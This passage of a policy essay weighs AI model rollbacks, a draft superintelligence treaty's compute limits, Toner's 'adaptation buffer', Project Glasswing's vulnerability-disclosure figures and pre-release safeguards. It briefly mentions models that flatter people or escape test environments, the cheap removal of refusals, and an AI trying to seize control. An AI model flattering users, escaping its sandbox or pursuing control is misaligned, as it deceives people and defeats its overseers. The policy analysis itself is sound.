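Anyone with 16 H100s could train a model for nearly a week without telling the authorities. Removing a model's refusals or training it on 1,000 worked examples of reasoning takes far less computing than that. People could also keep running open-weight models for hacking or fake nudes.

The draft treaty also would not cover most specialised scientific models. Training AlphaFold, for example, took too few calculations to reach even the draft's lowest limit, and the draft encourages research on narrow tools for uses such as drug discovery. A narrow model that helped someone design a toxin could therefore fall outside the rules. This scope is reasonable for a treaty about superintelligence, but it makes the treaty a poor defence against most of the misuse that prompts people to ask for rollbacks today.

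### Cheating, quitting and concentrated power

Scher and colleagues expect inspectors to find a data centre with 100,000 chips easily, and probably one with 10,000. They are unsure about 1,000, and think finding fewer than 100 could be quite difficult. By the earlier calculation, 1,000 hidden H100s could complete a banned training run in about 12 days, and 100 could do it in about four months.

They reply that the search for secret projects would rely on intelligence agencies, surprise inspections and whistleblowers as well as inspectors. They also set the training limit deliberately low. A run just over it would use less computing than it took to train DeepSeek-V3, an open-weight model from 2024, so a small hidden cluster would be unlikely to produce a superintelligence unless methods improved a great deal. The verification plan therefore depends heavily on the research limits to prevent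 such improvements, and those limits are harder to verify.

A country could also leave the agreement openly. Because the draft lets countries keep their chips, one that left could resume training quickly. If the chips and the factories were destroyed, a country might need a decade or more to rebuild, but everyone would lose the use of existing AI. Scher and colleagues prefer keeping the chips, sanctioning countries that quit and, as a last resort, disrupting their projects.

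Scher and colleagues' main precedent is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. It probably kept the number of nuclear powers low, but India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea still built weapons. Scher and colleagues concede that precedent shows a rule is feasible, not that it will work, and they think even one superintelligence would be too many. By that standard, a treaty as successful as the nuclear one could still fail.

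The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* points out that enforcing nuclear limits has taken decades of diplomacy and even military confrontation. It adds that those limits were at least somewhat enforceable because a bomb needs enriched uranium. The MIRI plan relies on chips in the same way, but the computing power needed for a given AI capability falls to a third each year, while the uranium needed for a bomb does not.

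The draft would also give a few governments a great deal of power. The United States and China would at first be the only members of its ruling council, each with a veto. Governments would track researchers as well as chips. Scher and colleagues reply that the present course is worse, because superintelligence might leave between one and ten people in control of the most powerful technology in history. This argument persuades only people who think superintelligence is fairly likely and fairly near. Anyone who doubts that is being asked to accept new surveillance as protection against something that may not happen.

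They acknowledge that governments currently lack the political will for such an agreement, and propose building up to it in stages. Partial versions would provide less time. In their 2025 estimate, the United States could pause alone for about six months before a Chinese company caught up. A pause by both countries without enforcement elsewhere might last a couple of years.

### Using the delay to prepare

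People may be able to make a capability less harmful before it spreads, even if nobody can stop it from spreading. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Helen Toner calls the time between a capability's appearance in a leading model and its wide availability an "adaptation buffer". Toner, who works on AI policy and used to sit on OpenAI's board, thinks governments should use this time to strengthen defences instead of trying to keep dangerous capabilities rare forever.

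She distinguishes between controlling the most advanced models and controlling a fixed level of capability. Governments can keep watch on the most advanced models because training them takes an enormous number of chips. But terrorists only need a model good enough to attack a power grid, for instance, and the cost of reaching any fixed level keeps falling. A permanent ban on that level would have to cover more and more people and smaller and smaller computers.

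The buffer can start before the capability exists, if defenders have a reliable forecast. A defence that takes time $d$ to put in place will be ready if

$$d\le t_{\text{spread}}-t_{\text{warning}}$$

where $t_{\text{warning}}$ is when defenders learn what is coming and $t_{\text{spread}}$ is when attackers can get it. Better forecasts make the first date earlier. Keeping a new model private, or delaying open-weight versions, makes the second one later. A rollback could do the same, so it may be worthwhile even if everyone knows it will fail within a year.

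Toner's suggestions for defending against hacking include training the companies that run critical infrastructure, building the best models into defensive software, and planning how to recover from a major attack. For biological threats, she mentions screening orders for synthetic DNA, stockpiling protective equipment, and developing vaccines that work against many viruses. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) similarly argues that controlling who has a capability becomes less feasible as more developers can build it, so societies should also work to reduce the harm that a given amount of spread causes.

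The plan could easily fail. Toner says that several new threats might arrive at once, or that hospitals and power companies might take too long to change their systems. A new technique could also make existing models much better at hacking, which would leave almost no time to prepare. Scher and colleagues add that some attacks, possibly including those with biological weapons, may be far cheaper to carry out than to defend against.

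### The head start with Mythos Preview

Anthropic tried something like this in April 2026. Through a programme called Project Glasswing, it gave Mythos Preview to about 50 organisations that build or maintain important software, instead of releasing the model to the public. In early June it added about 150 more, including power, water and healthcare organisations, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). Each had to meet security requirements first. Anthropic thought that hundreds of thousands of organisations would eventually need such tools.

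Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws in about the first six weeks. Mozilla fixed 271 in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found with Opus 4.6 two versions earlier. The numbers are impressive, but they come from the model's developer and its partners, and outsiders can't see how many of the 10,000 flaws the partners have fixed in their own products.

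Anthropic also searched open-source software, which anyone may inspect and volunteers often maintain. The results there are easier to follow. The May figures come from *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026), a mailing-list post that quotes the company's running count. The November figures come from the dashboard itself (Anthropic, 2026).

| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
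|---|---|---|
| Flaws reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Projects affected | 281 | 680 |
| Flaws that maintainers had fixed, as far as Anthropic knew | 97 | 629 |
| Share fixed | 6% | 12% |
| Reported but not known to be fixed | 1,499 | 4,458 |

Between those dates Anthropic reported about 21 flaws a day, and maintainers fixed about three. At that rate, maintainers would need nearly four years to clear the outstanding reports. That estimate is probably too pessimistic, because some of the reports are wrong or duplicates and Anthropic may have missed some fixes. The counts also include flaws found by Anthropic models other than Mythos Preview.

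There were too few people to fix the flaws, and by May some maintainers had asked Anthropic to report them more slowly. Companies fixing their own code moved much faster. In three weeks, Anthropic's business customers fixed more than 2,100 flaws using Opus 4.7, a weaker model already on general sale. Money and staff for maintainers might therefore have helped more during the buffer than access to a better model.

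VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) is harsher. The security company found only 217 flaws marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger, out of 37,966 possible flaws the models had flagged. It isn't clear why 217 differs from 629, but comparing either number with 37,966 is unfair because Anthropic had not yet told maintainers about most of them. Cornelißen's *Glasswing* (2026) also concludes that part of the criticism misreads the figures, and notes that they exclude fixes that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco make to their own software.

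VulnCheck's complaint about the burden on volunteers is stronger. Outside firms checked 6,376 of the flagged flaws and judged 94% of them real, but Anthropic sent more than 3,000 others to maintainers without that check, in some cases because the maintainers had asked for everything. Poireault (2026) writes in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* that Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used program cURL, received 45 reports and had analysed 34. Nineteen were not vulnerabilities, and he had confirmed six as low severity. One project may not be typical, but a maintainer who spends days on false alarms has less time for real flaws.

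A fix also protects only the people who install it. Attackers can use a published fix to work out an attack, as GLM-5.3 did with Firefox, so the programme could put people who update slowly in more danger for a time.

Nobody seems to have measured the most important outcome, which is whether attackers now find fewer ways in. VulnCheck counted 442 published flaw reports that credited Anthropic and knew of only two of those flaws that attackers had exploited. Defenders may have fixed them first, or most of the flaws may have been of little use to attackers. *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026) discusses "Black October", a wave of critical vulnerability disclosures that some people took as the moment when AI's cyber risks became real. Lambert thinks that more people and money are now going into repairs, and he regards the strain on emergency responders as a sign of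 "the system working", though it may also be a sign that the system had too little time.

The head start was short. On 2 June Anthropic wrote that, as far as it knew, no developer had safeguards strong enough to release such a model publicly. A week later, nine weeks after the programme began, it released Fable 5 with safeguards. Open-weight models are taking longer to catch up, as no published test seems to show that one has matched Mythos Preview. But Anthropic expected many other companies to have similar models within six to twelve months of June, and the six-month mark is about now.

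### What has to happen before release

Several measures can make a later rollback possible, and developers have to take most of them before a model reaches the public.

A developer can find out by testing which of the four situations it would face. It should test what the model can do without its safeguards, especially if it plans to publish the weights, and whether existing models can do the same. Toner also recommends trials that measure how much a model helps people with dangerous biological work. The results can serve as a warning to defenders as well as a guide for the developer. However, one company's caution achieves little if another ignores the same danger. Özcan and colleagues point out that a company is free to publish a model that a rival would consider too dangerous to release. They criticise Meta for releasing its Llama 4 models without a public assessment against its own safety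 framework.

Securing a model's weights matters even before release, because if they are stolen, a model that only its developer could run can become one that nobody can recall. Mark and Scher base their approach to regulation on nuclear power, where a reactor needs separate licences for construction and operation and must have features that prevent accidents. For AI, they suggest keeping some systems off outside networks and blocking attempts to copy the weights out. Each additional cloud company that holds the weights gives thieves another target, so wide distribution makes even a hosted model somewhat harder to withdraw.

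Staged access lets a developer find problems while it has few users and knows who they are. Identity checks let it remove some users and keep others. Anthropic had to switch off Fable 5 for everyone in June partly because it could not check users' nationality. It does have a verification programme that gives security professionals access with fewer restrictions. But identity checks also exclude people who cannot prove who they are and give attackers a reason to steal approved accounts.

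A developer that wants to publish weights could first offer the model on its own servers for a trial period, as Z.ai roughly did with GLM-5.3. Özcan and colleagues would go further and make openness depend on evidence that the developer can manage the risks. Mark and Scher compare this kind of approval to drug regulation, where a company must pass several stages before selling a drug and must keep monitoring it afterwards. They are more confident that American courts would accept approval rules for models than secrecy rules for research, but they worry that agencies would be too slow.

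Nobody knows how long a trial should last. A few weeks might be enough to discover that a model flatters people or escapes its test environment, but would not have been enough to discover that older models could learn to reason at length. A year-long trial would uncover more of these unexpected capabilities and behaviors, but less cautious developers could publish similar models in the meantime.

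Finally, people who depend on a model need something to fall back on. A hospital that cannot work without the model gives its provider a strong reason to delay a shutdown. The provider could keep an older model running and ask important customers to test it before an emergency. The fallback also has to lack the dangerous capability. Opus 4.8 was a convenient replacement for Fable 5, but in Anthropic's tests it could find the same vulnerabilities.

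### Stop the release or strengthen the defences?

People who agree that recalls are unreliable draw different conclusions. Scher and colleagues argue that governments should stop anyone from training dangerous models. Developers cannot predict what a new model will be able to do, so a single failure of a limit set too high could be disastrous. Özcan and colleagues take the milder position that developers should be able to publish weights, but only after showing that it is safe.

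Toner and Bernardi and colleagues think lasting control over a fixed capability is unrealistic, which makes defence more urgent. Restrictions also keep good tools from defenders. Project Glasswing had reached about 200 organisations by June, out of the hundreds of thousands Anthropic thought would need access. An open-weight model would be available to all of them at once, but also to everyone planning to attack them, and no government or company could take it away.

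The case for openness is stronger for hacking than for biology. Defenders can copy a software fix to millions of machines at almost no cost, and a model that finds flaws can often help repair them. A vaccine takes much longer to test, make and distribute, and there may not be one for a newly designed virus. A person could consistently accept open-weight models with fairly strong hacking skills and still oppose publishing one that gave real help with biological weapons.

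The two sides also disagree less about delay than their language suggests. Toner supports keeping new capabilities private for a time, and says that when she asks people who call for strict limits, many want a delay of only a year or two. She mainly objects to controls with no end date.

Toner also does not think adaptation would work against an AI system that was itself trying to take control. People have long experience with criminals who use new tools, but none with machines more capable than they are. She is more open to addressing that danger with controls on the largest computing clusters, including checks built into chips to verify agreements between the United States and China. Someone could therefore support defence and openness against hackers and still want a chip-based halt to prevent superintelligence.
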